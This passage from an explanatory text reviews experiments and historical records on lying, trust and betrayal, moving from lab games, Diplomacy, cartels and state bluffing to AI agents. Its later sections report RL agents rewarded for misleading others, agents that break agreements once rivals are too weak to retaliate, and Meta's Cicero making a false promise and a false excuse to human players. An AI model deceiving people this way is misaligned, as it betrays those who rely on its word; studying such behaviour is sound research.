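In Schweitzer and colleagues' study, the partner always misbehaved at the start. Lount, Zhong and colleagues varied the timing in *Getting Off on the Wrong Foot* (2008). Their 138 students played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a computer program that they believed was another person. The program either defected twice, at one of three points in the game, or never defected. It then cooperated for 30 rounds, whatever the student did. The program made no promises, so its defections were harmful but were not lies.

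| When the program defected | Students' cooperation in the last ten rounds | Rating of its trustworthiness (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds 1 and 2 | 69% | 4.6 |
| Rounds 6 and 7 | 77% | 5.2 |
| Rounds 11 and 12 | 92% | 5.1 |
| Never | 88% | 6.3 |

The earliest defections did the most lasting damage. After the latest defections, cooperation recovered completely, but the students still rated the program as less trustworthy than one that had never defected.

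Low cooperation in this game does not necessarily indicate distrust, because defecting against a partner who always cooperates yields a higher payoff than cooperating. Some students may have defected because they were confident that the program would keep cooperating. The ratings suggest that distrust also played a part, since students who had a bad start gave the lowest ones.

These findings do not show that every lie reduces trust. *Prosocial lies* (Levine and Schweitzer, 2015) examined lies that help the person who hears them. In the first experiment, a sender saw how a coin had landed and reported it to a participant, who then guessed the result. If the participant guessed correctly, the sender received $2 and the participant nothing. If the participant guessed wrong, the sender received $1.75 and the participant $1. The sender could therefore lie to get the participant $1, giving up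 25 cents to do so.

Afterwards, participants learned what the sender had known and played a trust game with the same person. Of those who had heard the generous lie, 56% passed their money, compared with 32% of those who had heard the selfish truth. When the sender had lied to help somebody else, 39% of participants passed their money, compared with 21% when the sender had told that person the truth, so gratitude wasn't the only reason for the difference.

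A generous lie differs from a selfish truth in two ways, so Levine and Schweitzer also tested generous truths and selfish lies:

| Sender's choice | Participants who passed after the truth | Participants who passed after a lie |
|---|---|---|
| Generous | 47% | 48% |
| Selfish | 26% | 24% |

Participants responded to the sender's generosity and hardly at all to her honesty. False promises may have done more damage in the earlier experiment because they concerned the money that the participant was about to hand over, and the partner broke them twice. In this experiment, participants read about a single lie to somebody else, about a coin or a random number. That gives them little reason to expect that the sender will keep all of the money in a trust game.

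A helpful lie gives people a reason to doubt the liar's next report. In their last experiment, Levine and Schweitzer described senders who had either told four helpful lies or told the truth four times. Some participants then played the trust game, and 57% passed their money to the liar, compared with 40% to the honest sender. Others heard the sender say whether the amount of money in a jar was odd or even. They could rely on her word, which paid $1.50 if it was true and nothing if it was false, or check it and receive $1 for certain. Relying on her made sense only if they thought she was at least two-thirds likely to be telling the truth. Of these participants, 37% relied on the liar and 57% on the honest sender.

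The same lies therefore made people more willing to give the sender money but less willing to believe her. Only the willingness to believe her is trust in a message. The trust game measures the willingness to give money, so an experimenter who used it alone would conclude that lying increases trust.

### Fewer lies without more cooperation

The Lyon experiment also shows that honesty and trust can increase without increasing cooperation. Investors who kept the same partner heard fewer lies and were more willing to believe large claims. They invested after 92% of three-star claims, compared with 77% when partners changed. But they invested in 58% of all rounds, compared with 60% with changing partners.

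Investing was the cooperative choice in this game because it at least doubled the pair's combined earnings, even if the card was blank, but the investor had to risk 70 tokens. More honesty didn't lead to more investment because honest managers admitted to poor cards. Managers claimed no stars or one star 28% of the time with fixed partners and 15% of the time with changing ones, and investors nearly always refused these offers. One star would have brought an investor 120 tokens on average, so an honest manager could talk her out of a deal worth taking.

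In the trust game with the scripted partner, by contrast, lies clearly reduced cooperation. Each time a participant passed the money, the pair's combined earnings rose from $6 to $18. Schweitzer and colleagues project long-run combined earnings of $16.72 a round after untrustworthy behaviour alone and $12.28 when lies accompanied it. Participants could benefit from the partnership only by passing the money, so the joint gain disappeared once they stopped trusting the partner.

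When players can't see each other's moves clearly, messages can also help them tell accidents from betrayals. Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017), in *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which errors sometimes changed their moves. Players could tell each other which move they had intended, and most told the truth, although lying carried no penalty. The messages increased cooperation when the payoffs already favoured it strongly but reduced it when the gains from cooperating were smaller, which suggests that talk helps partners who already have a reason to cooperate but can't replace that reason.

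Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), in *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*, compared people who could talk only before a repeated game with people who could keep talking during it. An initial conversation was enough for high and stable cooperation when players saw each other's moves exactly, but when they saw the moves imperfectly, cooperation started well and stayed high only if they kept talking. Talking may therefore help real partners avoid some of the breakdowns that bad luck causes in models such as Green and Porter's, even though nothing forces them to be truthful.

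Repetition doesn't guarantee honest talk, however. *Information Transmission under the Shadow of the Future* (Vespa and Wilson, 2020) studied pairs who met repeatedly and could have sustained full honesty as an equilibrium. Most came close to babbling, sending messages that conveyed little. The main obstacle was agreeing on how to share the gains, rather than dishonest character. An informed player who tells the truth gives up the profit from lying and wants something in return, but the pairs often couldn't settle on what. When they could coordinate on a reward for the information, honesty became common.

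### What short games for small stakes leave out

These experiments lasted an hour or two at most, and the sums were small, averaging about €15 for the students in Paris and €18 for the participants in Lyon. The relative gains from lying could still be large, since a manager in Lyon earned more than seven times as much if the investor accepted his claim. But because a lie cost a stranger only a few euros, the experiments don't show how people behave when a career or life savings are at risk, or how they feel when they discover that someone has lied to them about such things.

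Participants also had few ways to end a relationship. An investor could refuse to invest but still faced the same manager in the next round. Even when participants kept their money, Schweitzer and colleagues told them what the partner would have returned. In ordinary life, a person who stops dealing with a liar usually doesn't learn this, and so has little chance to discover that the liar has reformed. Schweitzer and colleagues acknowledge that this feedback favours recovery. Although "never" is too strong for what they measured, the lasting damage could be greater outside the laboratory.

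The partners were anonymous strangers with no friends in common. A long relationship might make a single lie easier to forgive, because there is more good behaviour to weigh against it, or harder, because the victim had relied on the liar for more. Lount and colleagues' late defections came after ten friendly rounds with a program, which is a poor model of a long business partnership.

Tergiman and Villeval point out that the managers in their experiment broke no law or professional code by lying, whereas real financial advisers may lose their licence or go to prison. But real advisers can sometimes escape their record, which a manager in a fixed pair couldn't do. Those caught in misconduct often find work at another firm, where new clients may not know about it.

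Experiments on pairs of strangers can't measure how far distrust spreads through an economy. In the Lyon experiment, exposing a manager's lie had little visible effect on how investors treated the next manager. Distrust spread much further after Bernard Madoff's investment fraud came to light in 2008. Tergiman and Villeval cite estimates by Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker (2018) that his victims lost about $17 billion directly, while the loss of trust reduced investment by about $430 billion.

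## Records of real betrayals in games, cartels and diplomacy

Outside the laboratory, researchers usually have to infer what players knew and intended from orders, prices and official papers, and they see only the dealings that left a record. Some of the best records come from an online board game, two American cartels and international disputes.

### Betrayal in online Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each play a European power in 1901 and fight over the continent. In each turn, called a season, they first negotiate, mostly in private, and then all submit their orders at once. The game has no dice and the larger force wins every battle, so players need allies whose units will support theirs, but nothing obliges allies to give the support they promised.

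Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2015), in *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*, studied 249 online games containing 145,000 messages. They looked for friendships in which two players had supported each other repeatedly over at least three seasons, and counted a friendship as betrayed if it ended with at least two hostile acts. An online season lasts nine days on average, so even the shortest of these friendships typically lasted nearly a month.

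Friendships were about five times as likely to turn into hostility as hostility was to turn into friendship. A friendship two seasons old had a 35% chance of ending, compared with 23% for one that had lasted ten seasons or more. Enemies made peace 7% of the time after two seasons of conflict and 5% after more than ten. Cooperation therefore seldom came back, but distrust may not be the only reason. A player who has lost cities to a former ally has less to offer, and only one player can win outright.

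Niculae and colleagues looked for warning signs by matching each betrayal with a lasting friendship of similar length at a similar stage of the game. They compared the messages players sent while still cooperating. Future betrayers wrote more positively than players in lasting friendships and said less about future plans than their victims. As the attack approached, betrayers became even more positive but less polite, while victims made more requests and became more polite.

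These signs predict betrayal only weakly. A statistical model that used them was right 57% of the time when classifying seasons as part of a friendship that would end in betrayal or one that would last. Always guessing the more common kind would have been right 52% of the time. The last season before a betrayal was also hard to identify, because only 14% of seasons qualified. The model's F1 score on this task, which combines the share of these seasons it caught with the share of its warnings that were right, was 0.31 out of 1. Predicting betrayal after every season would score 0.25.

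The model did better than the victims, but Niculae and colleagues acknowledge that their selection of cases guaranteed the victims would do badly. Every victim was still supporting the betrayer shortly before the attack, and a player who became suspicious and attacked first would appear in the data as the betrayer. The selection also leaves out pairs who made up after a single hostile act, so we can't learn from these games how often one betrayal ends an alliance. We can't tell when the betrayer decided to attack either, so some of the cheerful messages may have been sincere.

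In *It Takes Two to Lie* (2020), Denis Peskov and colleagues got closer to players' intentions by having senders in 12 games mark whether each message was a lie and recipients mark whether they thought it was. The games produced 17,289 messages, and *PU-Lie* (2025), which reuses the data, reports that about 4.5% were lies. Many of these lies weren't about moves. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) found that deceptive messages about moves made up less than 1.7% of the total, or at most about two dozen per game on average.

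Players reported telling the truth in about 95% of their messages, even in a game famous for treachery. Sobel's theory of credibility suggests one reason, which is that a false promise works best after a player has earned an ally's trust by keeping earlier promises.

Recipients were poor at spotting the lies, with an F1 score of about 0.23. A player who suspected as many messages as there were lies, and was right 23% of the time, would get the same score. Recipients did much better than random guessing, which would score about 0.05, but they still missed most lies. A computer model that took account of the conversation and the balance of power in the game did nearly as well as the players.

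The labels miss some kinds of deception. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), which assesses a program that plays Diplomacy, notes that some top players deceive intentionally without saying anything untrue. A player can also break a promise she meant when she made it, or break one on purpose and then claim she mistyped her order. The 4.5% is therefore a rate of admitted lies, and the true rate of deception is probably higher. Peskov's players also knew they had to judge messages for honesty, which may have made them more suspicious than usual.

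### A railroad cartel that kept restarting

Unlike a betrayed Diplomacy player, who can look for another ally, the railroads between Chicago and the Atlantic coast had to keep sharing the same traffic. In the 1880s they ran a cartel called the Joint Executive Committee, which was legal at the time. It set an official rate for carrying grain and assigned each railroad a share of the business.

Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, used weekly data from 1880 to 1886 to test whether the railroads had switched between cooperation and price wars, as firms do in his model with Green. Low rates alone don't prove a price war, because rail rates could also fall when the ice on the Great Lakes melted each spring and ships could carry grain more cheaply. Porter therefore estimated how rates depended on demand and costs, allowed for two levels of markup, and worked out which level fitted each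 week better. He rejected the hypothesis that demand and costs alone could explain the changes in rates.

Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013), in *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*, set his estimates beside what the newspapers and trade press reported at the time:

| Year | Weeks of data | Weeks the cartel held, according to the press | Weeks the cartel held, by Porter's estimate |
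|---|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| 1881 | 52 | 15 | 26 |
| 1882 | 52 | 48 | 41 |
| 1883 | 52 | 47 | 52 |
| 1884 | 52 | 22 | 33 |
| 1885 | 52 | 12 | 26 |
| 1886 | 16 | 7 | 16 |
| Total | 328 | 203 | 246 |

By either measure, the cartel broke down for at least half of 1881 and then held for most of the next two years, so its members clearly didn't punish each other forever. A government report of 1893 gives 251 stable weeks, close to Porter's total. But the press reports differ from his estimates by as much as 14 weeks in a single year, which makes it harder to work out what set off each price war.

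Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, looked for the causes of the price wars. If suspicion of a particular railroad had started them, they should have tended to follow weeks in which a line carried an unusually large or small share of the grain. According to Mariuzzo and Walsh, he found little evidence of this, and concluded instead that unexpected changes in demand set off the wars. Using grain prices, Mariuzzo and Walsh similarly found that the cartel tended to lapse after the New York grain market had surprised traders.

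This fits Green and Porter's account, in which bad luck can start a price war without anyone cheating. But the railroads may have mistaken weak demand for cheating, or quarrelled over how to divide the reduced traffic. Rates and tonnages can't settle the matter, because they don't show what the managers believed, and the official rates wouldn't show secret discounts. Ellison considered whether the railroads had given such discounts, which Green and Porter's model rules out, and his estimates gave their theory only some support.

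### The sugar refiners who discussed their suspicions

From the late 1920s until 1936, American sugar refiners colluded through a trade association called the Sugar Institute. Detailed notes survive from its weekly meetings, so historians know something of what the refiners thought of one another. Genesove and Mullin (2001), in *Rules, Communication, and Collusion*, used the notes to study how the refiners dealt with suspected cheats.

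The institute's members agreed to do business on standard terms so that hidden price cuts would be easier to notice, but the institute didn't fix prices or output. At meetings, the refiners interpreted the rules and adapted them to new circumstances. They could also explain actions that others might have taken for cheating, and they discussed whether anyone had cheated. Some refiners had, but the others retaliated only to a limited extent and the institute carried on. Genesove and Mullin attribute this restraint partly to the refiners' contracts with their selling agents.

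Unlike the patient firms in simple models of permanent punishment, the refiners occasionally cheated, and they investigated before retaliating.

An investigation can help even if the accused may lie. In the workshop, bad pay was 12 times as likely after a lie as after an honest report, and Ana could earn at most 0.82 per round. Suppose Ben hears her explanation before he punishes her, and this clears her in half of the cases where she was honest but never when she lied. Bad pay that she can't explain is then 24 times as likely after a lie, and she can earn at most 0.91. If her explanations cleared her just as often when she had lied, the ratio would stay at 12 and the hearing would not help them. Standard terms may have helped the sugar refiners in this way, by making false excuses easier to check.

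The institute's survival shows that a cartel can work without permanent punishment. It doesn't show that most cartels avoid such punishment, because a cartel that collapsed after its first accusation would have left no long record of meetings to study. Threats can matter even when firms rarely carry them out. American bromine producers explicitly threatened each other with price wars before the First World War, and their letters indicate that these threats were an important reason they cooperated.

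### Whether a bluff costs a state its credibility

A government that threatens to fight over an island has a reason to exaggerate its determination. In *The Might of the Pen* (2002), the political scientist Anne Sartori explains why its rivals might believe it anyway. She treats diplomacy as cheap talk in an endlessly repeated game, in which states care a great deal about some disputes and little about others. A state caught bluffing is less likely to be believed in the near future, and so less likely to get what it wants.

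Suppose a state would fight over half of its disputes. In these, getting its way is worth 10 without a war and 2 with one. In the other, minor disputes, getting its way is worth 4, and the state would rather give in than fight. Let k be the share of opponents who press on regardless of threats, while the rest back off if they believe a threat. A bluff in a minor dispute then gains the state 4 with probability 1 − k. With probability k, the opponent presses on and the state backs down, after which nobody believes its threats in the next three disputes.

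Being believed is worth 8(1 − k) on average in a serious dispute, so three disputes without credibility cost the state 12(1 − k). If it cares about those disputes as much as the present one, it does best to be honest when

4(1 − k) ≤ k × 12(1 − k), so k ≥ 1/3

An honest state concedes in minor disputes and more often gets what it wants peacefully in serious ones. Conceding doesn't harm its reputation for honesty unless it first made a false threat. Other theorists emphasise a reputation for resolve, or willingness to fight, which any retreat could damage.

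Sartori's historical examples include the Korean War. In 1950, China vowed to take Taiwan but didn't attempt it. That autumn it warned that it would intervene if American troops entered North Korea. American leaders dismissed the warning, and China then sent in its army. In a later book, she tested her theory statistically on disputes between states and found that opponents were more likely to escalate against a state they had recently caught bluffing.

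Daryl Press (2005), in *Calculating Credibility*, argues that leaders pay little attention to such records. In his view, they consider whether an opponent has the power to carry out a threat now and enough at stake to want to. He looked at what officials told each other during crises. In November 1958, for example, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to leave West Berlin. He let the deadline pass and later renewed the threat. Press finds that American and British officials took Khrushchev more seriously as Soviet nuclear forces grew, whereas they should have taken him less seriously each time if bluffing destroyed credibility.

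Some sceptics take a milder position than Press. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, a reply to the political scientists Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo, accepts that America's overall record probably affects how others judge its threats and promises. It rejects only the simpler view of reputation it attributes to commentators.

Sartori later partly agreed with the sceptics. In *International Reputation with Changing Resolve* (Sartori, 2016), a state whose willingness to fight is very likely to change between disputes doesn't acquire a reputation that influences later challengers. But if there is some chance of change, a determined state has a reason to build a reputation that it can use later, when it may be less willing to fight.

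Private messages can also carry information when a state has staked little of its reputation on them. In *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, Trager describes how Germany told Russia its position privately and in noncommittal language, so it risked no embarrassment at home and little damage if caught bluffing. Trager argues that such messages can still be believable because a threat may make the other side arm or look for allies, which discourages states from making threats they don't mean.

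The historical record makes it hard to choose between these views. Weak states are more likely to back down and also easier to challenge again, so a state that bluffed may face more challenges later even if nobody thinks it less honest. Researchers also have to infer bluffs from threats that a state didn't carry out, though the state may have meant them and changed its mind. They can easily miss successful bluffs, because an opponent who backs off never finds out whether the threat was real. Press's evidence is limited too, because he studied very dangerous crises, in which governments collect a lot of fresh information, and a rival's record may matter more in ordinary disputes. Officials may also take that record for granted and so not mention it.

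States' choices about whom to challenge can make a good reputation look useless. Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, uses this to explain a disagreement over historical crises collected by Paul Huth and Bruce Russett. When Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Stein removed many cases in which the threats weren't very credible, the remaining threats failed more often. Fearon argues that we should expect this if states choose their disputes carefully, because only a determined challenger will confront a defender whose threats are credible.

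Suppose 100 rivals are each considering a challenge. All of them would challenge a known bluffer, and 50 would back down when threatened. Only the 30 most determined would challenge a state with a reputation for honesty, and nine of them would back down. A researcher who looked only at the crises would find that threats worked 50% of the time for the bluffer and 30% of the time for the honest state. Yet only 21 rivals would persist against the honest state, compared with 50 against the bluffer.

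## Agents trained by reinforcement learning

Researchers who train computer players can replay a game thousands of times and change one rule at a time, whereas historians can't rerun a crisis to find out what a more honest government would have achieved. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward based on the results, and gradually favours the actions that earned more. It can learn to bluff even if its programmers never mention bluffing. When a raise with a bad card makes the opponent fold, the agent wins chips, so it raises with bad cards more often.

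### Two programs that learned to bluff

In *Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker*, Začiragić, Plaat and Batenburg (2025) trained two programs against each other at a small poker game. In their version, each player gets one card from a full deck and bets, then the dealer turns up a shared card and the players bet again. A player whose card matches the shared one has a pair, which beats any unpaired card.

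The first program used counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), a game theory method that keeps a running total, for every action in every situation, of how much more the program would have earned by always taking that action there. This total is called regret. Suppose the program holds a hopeless card with $1 in the pot, and its opponent folds to 70% of $1 bets. A bet then earns 40 cents on average and a check earns nothing. If the program currently bets half of the time, it averages 20 cents, so its regret for betting rises by 20 cents and its regret for checking falls by 20 cents. It chooses actions in proportion to their positive regret, so it will bet more next time. An opponent using the same method builds up regret for calling and so calls more often, until bluffing no longer makes money. In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' average strategies over all rounds of training approach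 an equilibrium.

The second program, a deep Q-network (DQN), learns only from the games it plays. Its neural network takes in the cards and bets it can see and estimates how many chips each action will eventually bring. At first the program acts at random. After each action, it compares its estimate with the reward that followed plus its estimate for the next situation, and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. As training goes on, it acts at random less and usually picks the action with the highest estimate, such as raising with a 4 if that has earned more than folding.

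After 100,000 training games, the CFR and DQN programs played another 100,000 against each other. Začiragić and colleagues counted a raise as a bluff if the player had no pair and a card below 10, and counted the bluff as successful if the opponent folded immediately. They also tried a stricter definition of a bluff, which compared each hand with the hands that usually led to the same action. Both programs bluffed, CFR more often under either definition. CFR's bluffs succeeded 36% or 37% of the time, depending on the definition, and DQN's 34% or 39%.

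Začiragić and colleagues concluded from the similar success rates that bluffing comes from the game rather than from the learning method. The fact that both programs bluffed is better evidence for this. A bluff succeeds only if the opponent folds, and each program faced a single opponent, so its success rate reflects how readily that opponent folded as much as how well the program bluffed.

Neither program had reached equilibrium, which usually takes CFR millions of rounds. CFR bluffed mostly with middling cards, whereas in von Neumann's model the worst hands make the best bluffs. But some of those raises may not have been pure bluffs, since a 9 sometimes wins without a pair and can still form one if the shared card hasn't appeared.

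Professionals have learned new ways to bluff from stronger poker programs. In 2017 the program Libratus beat top players at two-player poker, partly by making enormous "overbets". Noam Brown, who helped build it, recalled in an interview that it sometimes bet around $10,000 into a pot of $100 or $200, an account reproduced in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026). At the end of each day, the researchers gave the professionals a record of every hand Libratus had held, including those that would normally have stayed hidden. The professionals still lost, which fits the theory that a well-balanced bluffing strategy works even against opponents who know it.

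### How a useful channel dies

Suppose two agents play Ana and Ben in the workshop. They start with no shared language, so the sender's messages are random at first. By chance, the sender says "big" slightly more often about big jobs, so the receiver earns a little more by working when it gets that message. The sender then learns that it also earns $100 by saying "big" about small jobs. Once it does so for more than two thirds of them, the receiver loses money by working and learns to stay at home. This loss of trust ends a joint benefit, which does not happen in poker.

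From then on, no message affects the sender's reward, so its messages gradually become random again. The agents have reached a babbling equilibrium, which neither can leave alone. The receiver has only learned which action earns the most reward, without judging the sender's character.

Early experiments suggested that self-interested agents normally fail to communicate through cheap talk. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) reviews work by Cao and colleagues on agents that bargained through both formal proposals and free messages. When each agent learned to maximise its own reward, the agents coordinated only through the proposals. Jaques and colleagues also found that self-interested agents failed to use cheap talk in games where selfish play harms the group.

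*Emergent Communication under Competition* (Noukhovitch et al., 2021) showed that standard training can produce communication between agents whose interests partly conflict. In the paper's game, the sender and receiver each have a target point on a circle, and the receiver needs the sender's message to find its own target. The angle between the targets measures the conflict, from 0° (identical interests) to 180° (opposite interests). The agents communicated less as the angle grew, and hardly at all from about 120°.

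Conflict makes honesty less attractive to the sender because a receiver that learns the truth goes to its own point, which is as far from the sender's as the angle of conflict. A receiver that ignores the sender ends up 90° from the sender's point on average, so complete honesty benefits the sender only when the angle of conflict is below 90°. The agents still communicated to some extent at angles slightly above 90°.

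A message can influence the receiver without helping it. Noukhovitch and colleagues therefore distinguish communication from manipulation, in which the sender gains at the receiver's expense. In Cao's bargaining game, they found that communication emerged only if both agents benefited, and that a slight change to the game let competing agents communicate.

Messages can also be truthful but useless. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) describes agents whose messages contained information about their next actions but had no effect on any other agent. A researcher who only compared the agents' messages with their actions might wrongly conclude that they were communicating.

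An agent that learns to ignore cheap talk at least protects itself. It is more exposed if other agents can give it rewards, which some designers allow to encourage cooperation. *Deception in Social Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021) discusses a game called Harvest, in which apples grow back more slowly when fewer remain nearby. Agents that reward each other for holding back can keep the apples growing. But one agent could also reward the others for staying away from good areas and then take most of the apples itself.

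The victims might not learn to resist, because the payments count as reward and staying away could therefore register as success. Chelărescu suggests letting agents reject payments from those with a bad reputation. The Harvest deception is a hypothetical case in his review, and none of the experiments he cites trained an agent to carry it out. The closest is a 2020 study of the video game StarCraft II by Lin and colleagues, who reduced a team's win rate from 98.9% to zero by interfering with what one member observed. This shows how much a team can depend on one member's information, but the false information came from an outside attacker.

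### An agent rewarded for misleading others

Agents trained with ordinary rewards don't always learn to deceive, even in a game where deception seems useful. Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022), in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, built a game in which four blue soldiers try to drag a general to the edge of the map, one red soldier tries to find and shoot him, and a green soldier collects wood. Only red can see which team the others belong to. The soldiers can't talk, so they can reveal or hide their roles only through their actions.

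In half of the training runs, Aitchison and colleagues gave red a bonus for actions that would mislead the others about its role. The bonus is −log ρ, where

ρ = P(action, if the player is red) ÷ P(action, given what the observer believes)

By Bayes' rule, an observer who sees a player act multiplies the probability that the player is red by ρ. Suppose a blue soldier meets a stranger who has a 20% chance of being red, 20% of being green and 60% of being blue. Red and blue soldiers would walk to a tree 10% of the time, and green soldiers 70% of the time. The blue soldier therefore expects the stranger to walk to the tree 22% of the time, so ρ is 10% / 22%, or about 0.45. If the stranger is red and walks to the tree, the blue soldier's estimate that the stranger is red falls from 20% to 9%, and the red soldier gets a bonus of 0.79.

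Suppose a red soldier would fire towards the general half of the time and the others would do so only 5% of the time. That shot would raise suspicion to 71% and give red a penalty of 1.27. Red has to estimate what the observer can see and believes, so it isn't penalised for firing when it expects the observer not to connect the shot with the general.

| Result at the end of training | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
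|---|---|---|
| Average probability blue gave to players' true roles | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Red's score, from −10 to 10 | −8.7 | −7.2 |

A blue soldier who knew only how many players each team had would score 0.66 on the first measure. Aitchison and colleagues conclude that deceptive red players left blue worse informed than if it had observed nothing. But with four training runs of each kind, the margin of error on blue's score of 0.62 is 0.08, so the true figure could be above 0.66. The effect on play was small. Blue took longer to learn a winning strategy against the deceptive red players but ended up winning about as often, so being less sure of who was who hardly stopped the blue soldiers from cooperating.

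Without the bonus, red didn't learn to hide its role. Deception may have helped red little in this game, or been too hard to discover by trial and error. Green did become deceptive without a bonus, even though it had no conflict with the other players. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red was pretending to be green, so green had to avoid looking green to stop blue from shooting it.

### Broken agreements and punishment

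Agents can also fail to cooperate without any deception. Researchers found that agents trained independently on the repeated prisoner's dilemma kept defecting. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2018 method called LOLA, in which each agent accounts for how its moves will change what the other learns. These agents discovered tit-for-tat by themselves. Agents trained with a later method, M-FOS, discovered extortion, a strategy that pushes the other player into cooperating on unequal terms.

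In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) studied broken agreements in Diplomacy. They let agents that had been trained to play without messages make formal agreements for the next turn, either to leave each other alone or to carry out specific moves. The agents compared possible agreements by simulating the outcome of each. When agreements were binding, agents that could make them won up to two and a half times as often as agents that couldn't.

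When agreements were not binding, some agents accepted a deal, assumed that their partner would keep it, and then chose the move they expected to benefit them most. They won two or three times as often as agents that always kept their word.

Kramár and colleagues tried two defences. In the first, an agent stopped making agreements with anyone who had broken one with it. In the second, the victim spent the rest of the game choosing moves that maximised its own chance of winning minus the offender's. Refusing further agreements reduced the advantage of breaking them, and punishment reduced it further. When most players were punishers, an agent that broke its agreements whenever this looked profitable won less often than the punishers did.

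A dishonest agent then adapted to six punishers by choosing when to start breaking agreements. It learned to wait until it had a lot to gain and the others were too weak to retaliate effectively. On average, it first broke an agreement on turn 82 of 101 with non-aggression agreements and turn 93 of 110 with agreements on specific moves. It kept at least 99.7% of its agreements and won only 1% to 2% more often than the punishers. It won 53% of the games in which it broke an agreement, but it chose to do so when its rivals were already weak.

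Almost every agreement held, but the punishers' honesty was fragile. Punishing others also hurts the punisher, so an agent might do better by leaving it to others, and the punishers could themselves learn to break agreements. Unlike Green and Porter's firms, they never punished anyone for bad luck, because their agreements were precise and everyone could see the moves.

### Trust as checking less often

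Checking whether a partner kept an agreement usually takes time or money. Han, Perret and Powers (2020), in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, model trust as a way to save that time or money. Their model uses evolution rather than reinforcement learning, so players tend to copy strategies that have earned more and occasionally try a new one at random.

In each round of a prisoner's dilemma, both players earn 1 point if they cooperate and nothing if they defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 2 points and the other player loses 1. A player also loses 0.25 points each time it checks the other player's move. A tit-for-tat player has to check every round, so two of them earn 37.5 points each over 50 rounds. A truster starts the same way, but after three cooperative rounds, it cooperates without checking in about three quarters of the rounds. If it catches its partner defecting,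 it goes back to tit-for-tat. Two trusters earn 46.3 points each.

Trusters are vulnerable to a player that cooperates for exactly three rounds and then always defects. Against a truster that checks a quarter of the time, this player gets away with about four defections and earns only 10 points. If the truster checks one round in 50, the defector exploits it for about 31 rounds and earns 64 points, more than the 49 that two such trusters would each earn together. With these payoffs, a population of trusters can resist an occasional defector of this kind only if they check more often than about once in 29 rounds.

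In Han and colleagues' simulations, trusters were the most common type when checking took up to about 0.3 points from a player's score. Allowing trust usually increased cooperation, because players who might have given up on checking to save points could still cooperate. It reduced cooperation when checking took few points and trusters were careless. Short relationships with very high stakes also favoured the patient defector, because one large betrayal earned more than the few cooperative rounds a truster could hope for.

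Han and colleagues admit that they made this defector unusually dangerous by assuming that it knows exactly when its partner will stop checking. Real deceivers have to guess when that will happen. Trust in this model also means habitually not checking on a partner, so a player may keep trusting one that has already changed its behavior.

### Cicero and the dispute over its honesty

Later Diplomacy agents played against people. In 2022 Meta introduced Diplodocus, which plays the version of the game without messages, and Cicero, which negotiates in ordinary English. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, recalls in Dharna and colleagues' collection that Diplodocus once moved into his territory and then repeatedly used its units to support his. The support had no tactical purpose, so he took it as an offer of friendship. When he began to cooperate and left himself a little exposed,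 Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack.

Cicero combines a planner that chooses moves with a language model that writes messages to match them. In an online league, it scored more than twice the human players' average. Meta's researchers said they had trained it to be "largely honest and helpful", and one of them wrote that it would "never intentionally backstab".

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) searched the game records for *AI Deception* and disagreed. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. In another case, after a technical failure took Cicero offline for ten minutes, it told a player it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

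Park and colleagues argue that Cicero can't have just changed its mind about England, because it had planned the attack before it made the promise. The order of the messages supports this argument, but the messages don't show which moves the planner had selected when Cicero wrote to England. Either way, the promise misled England. Cicero's story about having a girlfriend was plainly false, though the language model had learned from human conversations and may have been repeating the sort of excuse people give.

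Zijlstra explains how Cicero could deceive people even though its messages matched its plans. When it intended to attack a player, the language model drafted honest messages, but a filter rejected all of them because sending them would hurt Cicero's position, so Cicero said nothing. After a move that annoyed an ally, it often apologised for not having seen the ally's message in time. Players usually accepted this excuse and kept cooperating, unless Cicero used it repeatedly on the same person. In Sobel's terms, the silence could deceive without being a lie. Training a program to describe its current plan accurately doesn't make it warn people when the plan changes.

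*More Victories, Less Cooperation* compared Cicero with people in 24 games, each with two to four human players and several copies of Cicero. The people knew they were playing with a bot, and marked which of their own messages were lies and which incoming messages they suspected. A program also compared promised moves with actual ones.

| | Human to human | Human to Cicero | Cicero to human |
|---|---|---|---|
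| Messages the sender marked as lies | 2.0% | 5.3% | not recorded |
| Messages the recipient suspected | 7.1% | not recorded | 14.4% |
| Messages with a detected broken promise | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Attempts at persuasion that succeeded | 21% | 9% | 11% |

Human players suspected Cicero's messages twice as often as each other's, although Cicero seemed to break its promises less often than they did. They spotted only five of the 45 lies they told each other. By the end of a game they could usually tell which players were bots, so they may have suspected Cicero partly because it was a machine.

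The broken-promise figures don't settle the dispute, because only about half of the cases the program flagged were real broken promises, and it missed nearly 30% of the real ones. It also looked only for promises about specific moves, so it would have missed a player who offered a false alliance without mentioning any moves. False alliances are a large part of what Park and colleagues objected to.

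Distrust did Cicero little harm. It won 20 of the 24 games, compared with the 14 or so expected from its share of the seats. In separate games between copies of Cicero, a player that sent meaningful messages about moves instead of random ones gained only about 0.2 extra territories, a difference that could be due to chance. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia gained it 2.8.

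## Language models that announce one action and take another

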